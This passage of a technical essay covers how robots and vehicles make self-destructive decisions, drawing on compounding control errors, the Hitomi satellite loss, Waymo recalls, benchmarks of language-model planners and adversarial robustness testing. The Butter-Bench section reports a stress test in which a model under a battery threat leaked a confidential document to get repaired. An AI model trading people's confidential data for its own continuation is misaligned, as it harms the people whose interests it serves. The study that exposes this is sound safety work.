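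An H1 had thrashed in a similar way in May 2025, also while hanging. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reported a YouTube channel's suggestion that the tether had disrupted the robot's sense of balance, and noted that Unitree had not confirmed any of this. The DeREK incident is therefore probably a case of a self-destructive decision, but this has not been established.

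*HAFO* describes the usual start-up order as putting the feet on the ground, adjusting the posture, starting the policy and only then releasing the rope. A program can enforce this by blocking the policy from starting until the feet carry weight. This check doesn't help if somebody lifts the robot while the policy is running, so an engineer should test that case as well.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

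The feedback loop also appears in the theory of imitation learning. The worst case given earlier, about *eT*²/2 wrong commands in *T* steps, closely resembles a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. As *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) restates it, a policy that differs from the demonstrator with probability *e* has a total loss over *T* steps of at most order *eT*².

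Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the loss. In the earlier example, going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises the expected number of wrong commands from nearly 50 to about 187. But *e* is an average over the situations the demonstrator got into, so it stays the same however long the robot runs. High accuracy on recorded demonstrations can't show what the policy does once the robot is in situations they don't cover.

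Later researchers asked whether a better training method could avoid the squared growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no method can avoid it in every task without further assumptions, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do as it goes along. The proof uses a task constructed so that errors compound. Errors compound less in many real tasks, because a robot arm that drifts a centimetre off course can often move back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reopened the question of how the number of demonstrations must grow with the length of the task. Under the standard argument, that number also grows with the square of the length.

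The more important change for robots concerns continuous actions. The original theorem treats an action as either matching the demonstrator's or not, but a joint target is a continuous number and is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that with such actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, as it does when *g* is above 1, even in control problems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable, as an upright two-legged robot is, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out this exponential growth.

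According to the same paper, plain imitation avoids this compounding if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the normal path. For a robot arm, this suggests that demonstrators should sometimes start from a bad position, such as near the table edge, and record the recovery. The paper also gives evidence that more sophisticated policy networks reduce the compounding.

These theorems don't apply directly to walking policies trained by reinforcement learning, which DeREK may have been running. Such a policy trains on the states its own mistakes lead to, so it can learn recoveries that a demonstrator never showed. But it learns them only for conditions the simulator includes. If the simulated robot never hangs from a rope, the physical robot can still enter the loop when it hangs from one.

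An engineer can check whether errors compound by running the policy on tasks of different lengths. If errors were independent, a run twice as long would contain about twice as many wrong commands. A much larger increase suggests that early errors are causing later ones.

### The loss of Hitomi

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray astronomy satellite, on 17 February 2016. It broke apart in orbit on 26 March, and JAXA gave it up a month later. JAXA had spent ¥31 billion on it, according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*. Engineers had written its control software by hand, and JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss through that software step by step.

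The satellite worked out its orientation using gyroscopes, which measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker, which measured where it was pointing. Gyroscope readings contain a small, steady error, or bias, so the software compared them with the star tracker's, estimated the bias and subtracted it. It used a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining measurements according to how reliable each one is.

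At about 04:10 Japanese time, after a planned turn towards a new target, the software reset this filter. The designers had made the filter react strongly after a reset so that observations could resume sooner, but this also made its bias estimate jump at first. On earlier occasions, star-tracker data had quickly brought the estimate back down. This time the tracker stopped supplying data almost immediately, probably because it had too few bright stars, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

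The star tracker was working again by about 04:14, but the software rejected its readings. To guard against occasional noise, the designers had programmed the software to ignore the tracker whenever it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree. The error in that estimate was growing by 21.7 degrees an hour and passed one degree in less than three minutes, so the software ignored the tracker's correct readings.

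The reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn a spacecraft by spinning the opposite way, then countered a rotation that didn't exist. This made the spacecraft really rotate at about the same speed, one full turn every 16 to 17 hours. A sun sensor on board could have revealed the rotation, but it was accurate over only 20 degrees and normal operation allowed 30, so the designers feared that using it would interrupt observations unnecessarily. Instead, they had the software check the sun's direction using its own estimate of the spacecraft's orientation. The check found nothing because that estimate was wrong.

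Magnetic coils normally reduce the wheels' momentum by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but because the orientation estimate was wrong, they pushed the wrong way or had little effect. By the last contact, which ended at 10:04, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum against a design limit of 120. JAXA estimates that they reached the limit within the next few minutes. The software then switched to a safe mode, in which thrusters were supposed to stop the rotation and turn the satellite to the sun.

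The table that converted a desired turning force into thruster firing times contained numbers with the wrong sign. JAXA had uploaded it on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that changed its mass distribution. An operator at a support company had copied figures from one program into another without knowing that negative figures had to be entered as positive, and nobody tested the result in the simulator.

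In JAXA's simplified example of the effect, a request for 100 units of turning force in the negative direction about one axis produced firing times of 0, −100, 0 and −100 for the four thrusters. A fuel-saving step then subtracted the smallest of these from all four, which gave 100, 0, 100 and 0, the firing times for the positive direction. An attempt to slow a positive rotation therefore sped it up, which led to more firing, so *g* was above 1 in the terms used for DeREK.

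According to JAXA's structural analysis, the boom and solar panels would break off if the spacecraft spun at between 90 and 150 degrees a second, depending on the part and the axis. Hitomi apparently reached that range at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after the thrusters first fired.

Telemetry confirmed the stuck bias estimate, the rejected star-tracker readings and the momentum in the wheels. No telemetry covers the final half-hour, so JAXA reconstructed the thruster firings in simulation. In the simulation, the wrong table made the satellite spin fast enough to break its structure. JAXA also corrected details in early press coverage. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* referred to a faulty gyroscope unit, but JAXA later found that a fault in that unit was very unlikely. Scientific American put the thruster firing at about 04:10,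 six hours too early.

JAXA also found no manufacturing problem in the parts that broke off. A mechanically sound satellite would have broken up under the same commands, so this was a self-destructive decision that human errors led to.

### What learning adds

Hitomi's spin grew because its controller's corrections increased the error. If Liv is right, DeREK's thrashing grew for the same reason. Hitomi shows that even a controller that doesn't learn can do this, and that it can also act on a false state estimate while rejecting the readings that would correct it.

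JAXA could identify the one-degree rule, the sun check and the wrong signs because somebody had written each of them down. A learned policy network has no line of code that determines when to disregard a gyroscope, so an engineer has to feed it readings and record its commands to find out when it does so. The engineer also cannot correct one rule and leave the rest alone. The repair is usually more training, which can change behaviour elsewhere, as it did in the Pong agents that forgot their penalties.

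Hitomi's rules were readable, but the spacecraft was still lost. Reviewers had noticed before launch that the bias estimate rose after a reset and decided, with some disagreement on the committee, not to readjust the filter. Written rules let people find a fault in advance, but someone still has to work out how several individually reasonable rules will interact.

Most robots with learned controllers also contain hand-written software, such as the program that estimates the robot's state and the formula that turns joint targets into torque. Engineers can inspect these parts as JAXA did after the Hitomi accident. Every rule that discards a reading needs a test in which the reading is right and the estimate is wrong. A safety check should use a sensor that doesn't feed the estimate under test. After any change to the settings, engineers can command a small correction in each direction about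 each axis and check whether the error shrinks. This test would have exposed the error in Hitomi's thruster table.

### States to try

Testing the learned part of the controller requires experiments. The following five states are a reasonable minimum to test on a legged robot, and all but the first apply equally to an arm.

| State | How to create it | Sign of danger |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Start the policy with the feet in the air; lift the robot while it walks | Leg swings grow from one cycle to the next |
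| Blocked limb | Hold a hand or foot against something fixed | Torque stays near the motor's limit |
| Frozen sensor | Keep repeating one old reading, for each sensor in turn | Commands drift in one direction |
| Delayed signal | Hold back readings and commands by a varying amount | Joints start to oscillate |
| Wrong payload | Add, remove or shift weight without changing the settings | The robot leans, or one motor works much harder |

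By the joint formula, if a limb is blocked, its target is half a radian (about 29 degrees) beyond the obstacle and the stiffness *a* is 150 newton-metres per radian, the motor pushes with 75 newton-metres for as long as the target stays there. A good policy moves the target back. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) reports tests in which a physical humanoid coped with objects blocking its movements as it stood up, and with a payload of up to 12 kilograms, twice the mass of its trunk.

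Engineers can also test what happens when a limb briefly loses power instead of being blocked. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), researchers cut the torque to zero for half a second, and the robot regained its balance. It also got up from a fall while carrying a soft 2.7-kilogram load, even on a slippery floor. These tests show that a policy can survive such states, but engineers need to repeat them many times to learn how often it fails.

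A frozen sensor is hard to notice because each reading looks normal. If the tilt reading sticks at three degrees forward, the policy may keep leaning the robot back until it falls. The effect depends on when the sensor freezes, so the engineer should repeat the test at several points in the stride. Programs that detect unfamiliar states during operation may miss this fault because the stuck value may have been common in training.

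The effect of delayed readings is easy to underestimate. A joint turning at five radians a second moves 0.1 radians in 20 milliseconds, so a policy whose readings are that late computes its target for a position the joint has already left. With a stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, this can put the torque out by 15 newton-metres. *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment*, by the robotics company Menlo, describes inserting random delays into the simulated motors' responses before running the company's walking policy on hardware.

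The first runs should be in a simulator. The *FALCON Deployment Guide* advises trying a policy in a second simulator before moving to the robot, and then starting with low stiffness and damping. Low stiffness limits the torque that a bad target can produce. On the physical robot, the safety rope should be slack enough for the feet to carry the full weight, because a tight rope would recreate the conditions DeREK was in. At every stage, the engineer should record the size of the commands as well as whether the robot stays up, since a robot can remain standing while its corrections grow.

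Testing faults one at a time can miss failures that occur only when faults combine. Hitomi had the wrong thruster table for four weeks without harm because the software didn't use it, and the stuck bias estimate on its own produced only a slow turn. The satellite broke up when the stuck estimate triggered a safe mode that used the wrong table. A team can test all ten pairs of the five states above by hand, including in whatever controller takes over after a failure. Automated search can cover the many more combinations that arise when the size and timing of each fault also vary.

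## Checking how planners weigh danger to the robot

A planner can wreck the robot by sending it somewhere it can't survive, even if the controller copes with every state in the table above. To choose between routes, goals or steps, the planner has to weigh danger to the robot against the time or effort needed to avoid it. An engineer needs to check how the planner does this and whether the numbers it uses are right.

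### How one wrong number changes the choice

Many planners give each candidate action an expected cost. The planner takes each mishap it knows about, multiplies its probability by its cost, and adds the results to the ordinary cost of the action, such as the time it takes:

expected cost = ordinary cost + *p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ + …

The planner picks the action with the lowest total cost. These costs resemble training rewards with the sign reversed, but the planner adds them up each time it chooses an action while the robot is working.

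Suppose a wheeled robot has to deliver a parcel in an office building. The numbers in this example are invented. The short route takes 40 seconds and runs along the top of an open staircase, where the robot has a 2 per cent chance of falling. The long route takes 100 seconds and has a 0.01 per cent chance of a fall. The robot loses one point for each second and 10,000 points for a fall.

| Numbers in the planner | Short route | Long route | Choice |
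|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 40 + 200 = 240 | 100 + 1 = 101 | Long |
| Cost of a fall entered as 1,000 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 100 + 0.1 = 100.1 | Short |
| Chance of a fall on the short route put at 0.2 per cent | 40 + 20 = 60 | 100 + 1 = 101 | Short |

If someone leaves a zero off the penalty for a fall, the planner calculates that the short staircase route is best, and the robot takes it. The planner switches to this route once the penalty drops below about 3,015 points, where the extra risk exactly offsets the 60 seconds saved. Underestimating the chance of a fall by the same factor has the same effect. With either mistake, the danger adds only 20 points to the short route's total, so an engineer can't tell which number was wrong from a log that stores only the totals.

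Now suppose the long route is blocked by a locked door. Passing the staircase at normal speed carries a penalty of 240 points. Passing at half speed takes 80 seconds and, say, halves the chance of a fall, so the penalty is 80 points for time plus 100 for the risk of falling, or 180. The designer has set the penalty for waiting for help at 150, so the robot waits. If the designer had set it at 200, perhaps after complaints about robots blocking corridors, the robot would have driven past the staircase at half speed, even though every number about the fall was correct. The engineer therefore has to check the penalty for waiting as well as the penalty for damage.

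A designer can also forbid an action, which amounts to giving it an infinite penalty. The designer then doesn't have to choose a weight, but the ban only covers dangers that somebody listed and that the software recognises. The robot also needs a permitted alternative.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles an hour. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed the car and drove on. This is Waymo's own account, from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published. The report covers 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as a tendency, on higher-speed roads, to "slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that may be too flooded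 to cross.

The water swept the car into Salado Creek, where a crew recovered it days later, according to KSAT's *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (2026). Government Technology quoted a company spokesman as saying that the car "was caught in the rising waters", but the recall report shows that it drove into water its software had already detected. A mechanically sound car following the same commands would have been swept away too, so this is a self-destructive decision unless the car came out of the creek undamaged.

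It is much less clear why the software drove on, because the cause field in the recall report is blank. The planner may have underestimated the probability that the water was impassable, or assigned too low a penalty to entering it. It may also have assigned too high a penalty to stopping, since a stationary car on a fast road risks being hit from behind. That would explain why the defect affects faster roads, but it is only a guess. A hand-written rule that slowed the car near water but never stopped it would produce the same behaviour without weighing any penalties.

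Slowing down makes sense for many hazards because a slower collision does less damage. It helps much less with deep or moving water, which can carry off even a slow car. A planner that treats water as a generic obstacle may greatly overestimate how much slowing down reduces the danger.

Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads. On the day of the accident, it added weather-related restrictions and changed the maps its cars use. NHTSA's 11 May letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026; ADS means "automated driving system"), required an amended report and said that the permanent remedy was still under development. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) also reported that the cars had received only an interim update.

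Such restrictions work only if the company learns about a flood before a car reaches it. In Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how another Waymo got stuck three times that afternoon with the newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen on board. The car first tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the right lane, although the left had less water and other cars were getting through it more easily. Its normal speed on the flooded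 road suggests that the software may have missed the water entirely, unlike in San Antonio, although a passenger can't tell what the software detected. The newspaper also asked Waymo how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, but Waymo didn't answer.

By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six US cities (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). The problem returned with the autumn storms. On 18 November, Campbell reported that several cars had caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of more bad weather (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Seven months after the San Antonio accident, Waymo does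 not appear to have published a permanent remedy. The traffic jams could be a sign of progress, but only if the cars stopped before entering the water.

A planner can also be too cautious about water. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. With expected costs, the car should stop when

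*p* × *C* > *S*

where *p* is the probability that driving on will wreck the car, *C* is the cost of that, and *S* is the cost of stopping. If losing the car costs a thousand times as much as a stop (another invented number), the car should stop whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 per cent. Close to that threshold, about 999 stops in 1,000 would be unnecessary. A company that wants fewer blocked streets has a reason to raise the threshold, and nothing in the daily traffic figures would reveal that it had gone too far until a car met deep water.

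### The pole in Phoenix

Two years earlier, on 21 May 2024, another empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. The collision did some damage to the car and injured nobody. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, and the recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

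1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system, which interprets the sensor readings, gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. No other object near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The report doesn't define "damage score" or specify whether the damage is to the car, the object or people. Most likely it estimates how bad hitting something would be, so that the car doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. In the delivery example, a score that is too low would correspond to entering 1,000 points for a fall that should count as 10,000.

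If so, the error could be hard to find by testing the perception system and the planner separately. The perception system might pass a test of whether it detects poles, and the planner might steer round the pole when given a correct damage score. The fault would have been in the damage score passed between them, so somebody has to check that score directly.

Neither the report nor the regulator's follow-up letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), explains how a low damage score for a utility pole got through design review, simulation and road testing. The four conditions partly explain it. A car driving down the middle of an alley never has the pole in its path, so the score doesn't matter. A mapped edge or a parked car beside the pole would also keep it away. The wrong score could therefore have been in use for a long time without consequences, like Hitomi's thruster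 table, until a car pulled over in the wrong place. Even so, an engineer who looked through the damage scores for common roadside objects should have noticed a low one for a pole.

Waymo fixed this defect quickly, updating the software in every affected car by 3 June and moving them all to a corrected map by 6 June. The map now included a hard edge near such poles, so a car could avoid them even if the damage score was wrong again. Water is probably a harder problem because the right response depends on its depth, which the surface doesn't show.

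### Avoiding one danger by entering another

Waymo has more directly acknowledged a possible weighing error in a case where no robot was damaged. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive into motorway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The report gives two possible faults, which may have occurred together: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it didn't recognise the construction zone.

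The two faults need different repairs. If the software failed to recognise the construction zone, the perception system needs work. If it recognised the zone but still entered it to avoid another hazard, the planner's priorities need correcting. Waymo changed both in June and also made its cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

In November, Waymo filed another recall over cars entering closed motorway lanes, and California barred the company's cars from the state's motorways, according to the Reuters report *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

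School buses posed a similar problem, although there the danger was to children. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing lights and then moved off before the lights went out. The software must have responded to the bus at first, so failure to detect it can't be the whole explanation. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations now under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed its remedy, so correcting a priority in one situation evidently doesn't guarantee the right choice in another.

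The public documents don't show which parts of Waymo's software were learned. A neural network could have produced the pole's damage score, or an engineer could have typed it into a table. The response to water could have come from a learned planner, a cost function or a fixed rule. These recalls are therefore good evidence about how planners fail but not about whether learning makes the failures more likely.

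### Language models as planners

Some robots use a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, as the planner. The model receives an instruction, camera images and perhaps a map, and chooses the next step by writing text. That text may discuss risks, but the model usually has no table of penalties that an engineer could check for one set too low. The engineer has to infer what the model gives weight to from its choices.

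In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested language models as robot planners at Andon Labs. They used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. Ready-made software handled steering and obstacle avoidance, so the tests mostly measured the models' planning. At each step the model chose an action, such as driving a given distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message.

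The overall job was to fetch butter for someone in an office. Five tasks tested parts of it:

- finding the delivered packages near the exit;
- working out which one held butter;
- noticing that the recipient had moved;
- waiting until the recipient confirmed the pick-up;
- planning a long journey in stages of no more than four metres.

A sixth task combined the other five. Each model tried each task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40 per cent of its runs, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (37), GPT-5 (30), Gemini ER 1.5 (27), Grok 4 (23) and Llama 4 Maverick (7). Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95 per cent.

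The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be chance, but with 30 runs per model, the ranking among the best models means little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 12 successes, Claude Opus 4.1 had 11, and Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for reasoning about physical tasks, had eight. Sharrock and colleagues concluded that this training hadn't helped, but they also noted that ER 1.5 responded about as fast as Google's smaller Flash model, so they may have been comparing a small model with a large one. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

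The path-planning results are more relevant to self-damage. The models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of five runs. Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because failed attempts let the robot drift round a corner until it was close enough to the kitchen. A success rate can hide bad plans when something else, such as the obstacle-avoidance software, keeps them from doing harm.

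None of the six scores measured damage to the robot, but the researchers came across two ways in which a model could send it down the stairs. In the first, the model directed the robot down the stairs as if it could walk. Once the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels, it began to avoid the stairs. This detail is easy to overlook. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each task) printed in the paper mentions the robot's tray and lack of arms but not its wheels.

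In the second case, the model tried to warn people about stairs. It moved the robot closer to take a photo, misjudged the movement and drove it off the edge. Information about the wheels wouldn't have helped, because the model already treated the stairs as a hazard but didn't account for its own inaccurate driving when deciding how close to go. These observations show that such decisions happen, but Sharrock and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred, which models were involved or whether the robot was damaged.

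The researchers also tested whether a threat to the robot could make a model misbehave. They let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to repair it in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 wouldn't share the text on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The published exchanges don't include the same request without the threat, so the low battery may have made no difference. The idea behind the test is still useful because a planner that gives the robot's survival too much weight could put it ahead of people's interests.

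### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Under Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with protecting or obeying people. Google DeepMind named its ASIMOV benchmark after him. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark, a large set of text and image questions about what is safe for a robot to do. "Semantic safety" here means common-sense safety, which depends on what objects are and how people use them.

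*Gemini Robotics* (2025) tests how well models judge whether something is safe, using image questions and injury scenarios, some of which come from real injury reports. The score is the share of a model's judgements that match those of human assessors. Google's general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performed about as well as its robot-planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, on both the image questions and the injury scenarios. The paper interprets these results as showing a strong understanding of physical safety.

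Such a score has limited value for predicting self-destructive decisions. Injury reports describe harm to people, and a staircase that is safe for a person can destroy a wheeled robot. The score also counts every mistake equally. In the delivery example, the robot could lose 10,000 points by wrongly judging a staircase safe and 150 by wrongly judging a corridor dangerous. Two models with 98 per cent accuracy could have very different expected losses, depending on which questions they got wrong.

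ASIMOV-2.0, which Google DeepMind released with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is more relevant to the problem. It adds generated videos, covers more of the rare injuries, and includes questions about the severity of risks and the consequences of actions. It also includes tasks with physical constraints, which require the kind of knowledge that Andon Labs' model lacked when it sent a wheeled robot downstairs.

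The original ASIMOV paper also tested "constitutions", sets of written rules that a model consults before it decides. Programs can generate these rules, adapt them to a particular environment and amend them, and the amendments can bring the model's answers closer to human judgement. Telling a model that its robot has wheels is a very short constitution. Sharrock and colleagues doubted that this approach would scale, because nobody can list every physical limit of a complicated robot, and argued that models need to learn their own limitations. Generating the rules automatically only partly answers this objection. People no longer have to think of each rule, but the program can miss a limit too, and no rule helps if the robot drives less accurately than the model assumes.

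*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers of safety that Google DeepMind uses so that it doesn't rely on a model's judgement alone. The model reasons about safety before it acts, and separate low-level systems handle tasks such as avoiding collisions. For the stairs, the equivalent of those systems would be a sensor under the robot that stops the wheels at a drop, even if the planner's command is to keep moving.

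### Testing recognition and action separately

The San Antonio car and the robot that drove off the edge both failed after their software had registered the danger, in choosing or carrying out a response. An engineer should therefore measure both the probability *d* that the software recognises a hazard and the probability *s* that the robot then acts safely. If every missed hazard leads to damage, the probability of damage at each hazard is 1 − *ds*. With *d* at 99 per cent and *s* at 90 per cent, this is 10.9 per cent. Perfect recognition would only reduce it to 10 per cent, while raising *s* to 99 per cent would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

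To measure *s* for a planner with explicit costs, the engineer can insert the hazard directly into the planner's input, first as a certainty and then at lower and lower probabilities. The planner should stop or choose another route until the probability is low enough to justify going on. If it keeps going when the hazard is certain, better sensors won't help. The engineer can then vary each cost to find where the decision changes, as it did at 3,015 points in the delivery example. A cost just above that point is worth rechecking, because a small error would reverse the decision.

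Damage scores are even easier to check. The engineer can print the scores for ordinary objects in order, from a plastic bag to a concrete wall, and look for any object in the wrong place. This doesn't require driving the robot, and it would probably have revealed the pole's misplaced score.

A planner should also keep accounting for a hazard after it disappears from view. In another of Waymo's November recalls, according to The Straits Times, a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision occurred. Testers can hide a hazard halfway through a test to check whether the planner still allows for it.

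An engineer can test a language model by showing it a photo of a staircase, asking whether the robot can go down, and then giving it a task for which the stairs are the shortest route. The most important runs are those in which the model answers correctly but still sends the robot over the edge. A padded drop or a simulator allows these runs without damaging the robot. Repeating the task with tighter and tighter deadlines gives a rough measure of how much danger the model will expose the robot to in order to save time. In a planner with explicit costs, that tradeoff is already written down as a number.

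## Testing before release, and why tests cannot rule the behaviour out

The checks so far cover particular faults in the objective, the controller and the planner. Engineers also have to test the whole robot before release, because some faults appear only when these parts work together. A good demonstration is weak evidence that the robot is reliable. Agia distinguishes a learned policy's capability, which a demonstration can show, from its reliability when conditions vary freely.

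### Five stages of testing

It makes sense to put the tests in order of what a failure costs, so that most failures happen where they break nothing.

The easiest test is to run the policy in a second simulator. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator it was trained in. In *LoComposition* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot trained without operating limits did this, crossing the terrain with movements that the physical robot's limits would not allow. A second simulator calculates contact and friction differently, so behaviour that depends on the first simulator's errors will often stop working. The test can't expose an error that both simulators share, such as leaving out gear wear.

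Next, engineers can add damage to the simulation. They set limits on joint torque, motor temperature and landing speed, and count a run as a failure if the robot exceeds any of them, even if it completes the task. Yu and Kriegman's simulator, in which glued connections broke above a threshold, shows that the damage model can be simple. But the test can detect only the kinds of damage the engineers modelled, and a limit measured on a new knee joint may be too high for a worn one.

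The third stage is automated search, in which a program looks for conditions that make the robot fail. It can find failures that people and random tests miss, but only under conditions the program can vary.

In the fourth stage, engineers test the physical robot on a safety rope, with real motors, delays and heat. Runs are slow, so they can do far fewer of them. The rope also prevents the impact after a fall, so engineers learn little about how badly the robot would damage itself. A tight rope can also cause failures, as it may have for DeREK.

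The last stage is a limited release, in which a few robots work in real places with staff nearby who can stop them. Only this stage includes situations that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo's flooding fault, for example, was found in service. However, a small number of robots may take years to encounter a rare situation. When one of them fails, engineers should recreate the situation in simulation and add it to the earlier stages as a test that every later version of the software must pass.

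### Searching for the smallest disturbance that causes a fall

A random test draws pushes, sensor errors and commands by chance. A search treats them as unknowns in an optimisation problem. If *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₜ are the disturbances at each step of a run, the problem is to

minimise the largest |*d*ᵢ|, subject to the robot falling

Researchers look for the mildest sequence of disturbances that topples the robot. They cannot try every sequence, because six disturbances at each of 500 steps already make 3,000 unknowns. Instead, they set a limit on the disturbances, train a second neural network to topple the robot within that limit, and lower the limit until the network no longer succeeds.

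Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Their second network, the adversary, observed the robot's state and chose the next disturbance. Reinforcement learning trained it with a reward that took off a point for every step the robot stayed up and added

*c*₁ × tilt + *c*₂ × (roll speed² + pitch speed²) + *c*₃ × torque overload

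These extra terms rewarded the adversary for nearly making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues also penalised networks whose output could change abruptly, because otherwise the disturbances jumped between extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

A simpler design would reward the adversary for lowering the walking policy's reward. When researchers tried this, the robot never fell. A fall ended the run at zero, while a robot that kept walking badly went on collecting penalties, so the adversary scored more by keeping it upright. For the same reason, a walking policy can score more by falling during training.

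Their first target was a simple policy without cameras, trained with the method behind legged_gym. The simulated robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They also ran four standard tests within the same force limit: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the trained adversary toppled the robot every time.

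The second target was a much more robust policy, which had helped a team win an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could change the speed commands by up to half a metre per second, falsify the tilt and heading estimates by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. Within these limits, no single type of disturbance toppled the robot, but every combination of two did, so testing each type separately would have missed these failures.

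Shi and colleagues then tried false estimates and bad commands on the physical robot, on flat ground. With errors of up to 3 degrees it lost its balance, and they cut the test short to protect it. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it stayed up. Both results matched the simulation. During an ordinary indoor walk, the robot's state estimate was wrong by almost 3 degrees at its worst, so errors large enough to unbalance it do occur.

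The search shows that a fall is possible within normal limits, but not that it is likely or how often it will happen. The adversary timed each error to do the most harm, based on what the robot was doing. Ordinary errors aren't timed this way, and the policy seldom failed in the field.

People had much more trouble finding such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. Those three took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to make the robot fall, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary limited to similar information and five changes a second. Longer practice would probably have helped the volunteers, but few engineering teams have a hundred testers.

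The same method can find kinds of damage other than falls. By changing the reward weights, the researchers produced one adversary that made the robot hit its own front leg and another that pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. They also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 whose conventional controller plans movements with a hand-built model of the robot, so this weakness isn't limited to learned policies.

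### Repairing a weakness and searching again

The disturbances a search finds can also be used as training data. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with a 5 per cent chance of meeting the adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple the retrained policy, even with estimate errors of up to 5 degrees. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

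The simple policy was harder to repair. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately left sideways pushes out of its original training. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted these pushes, but a second adversary toppled it to the right. Each search tends to find only one way of making the robot fall, and the researchers acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness.

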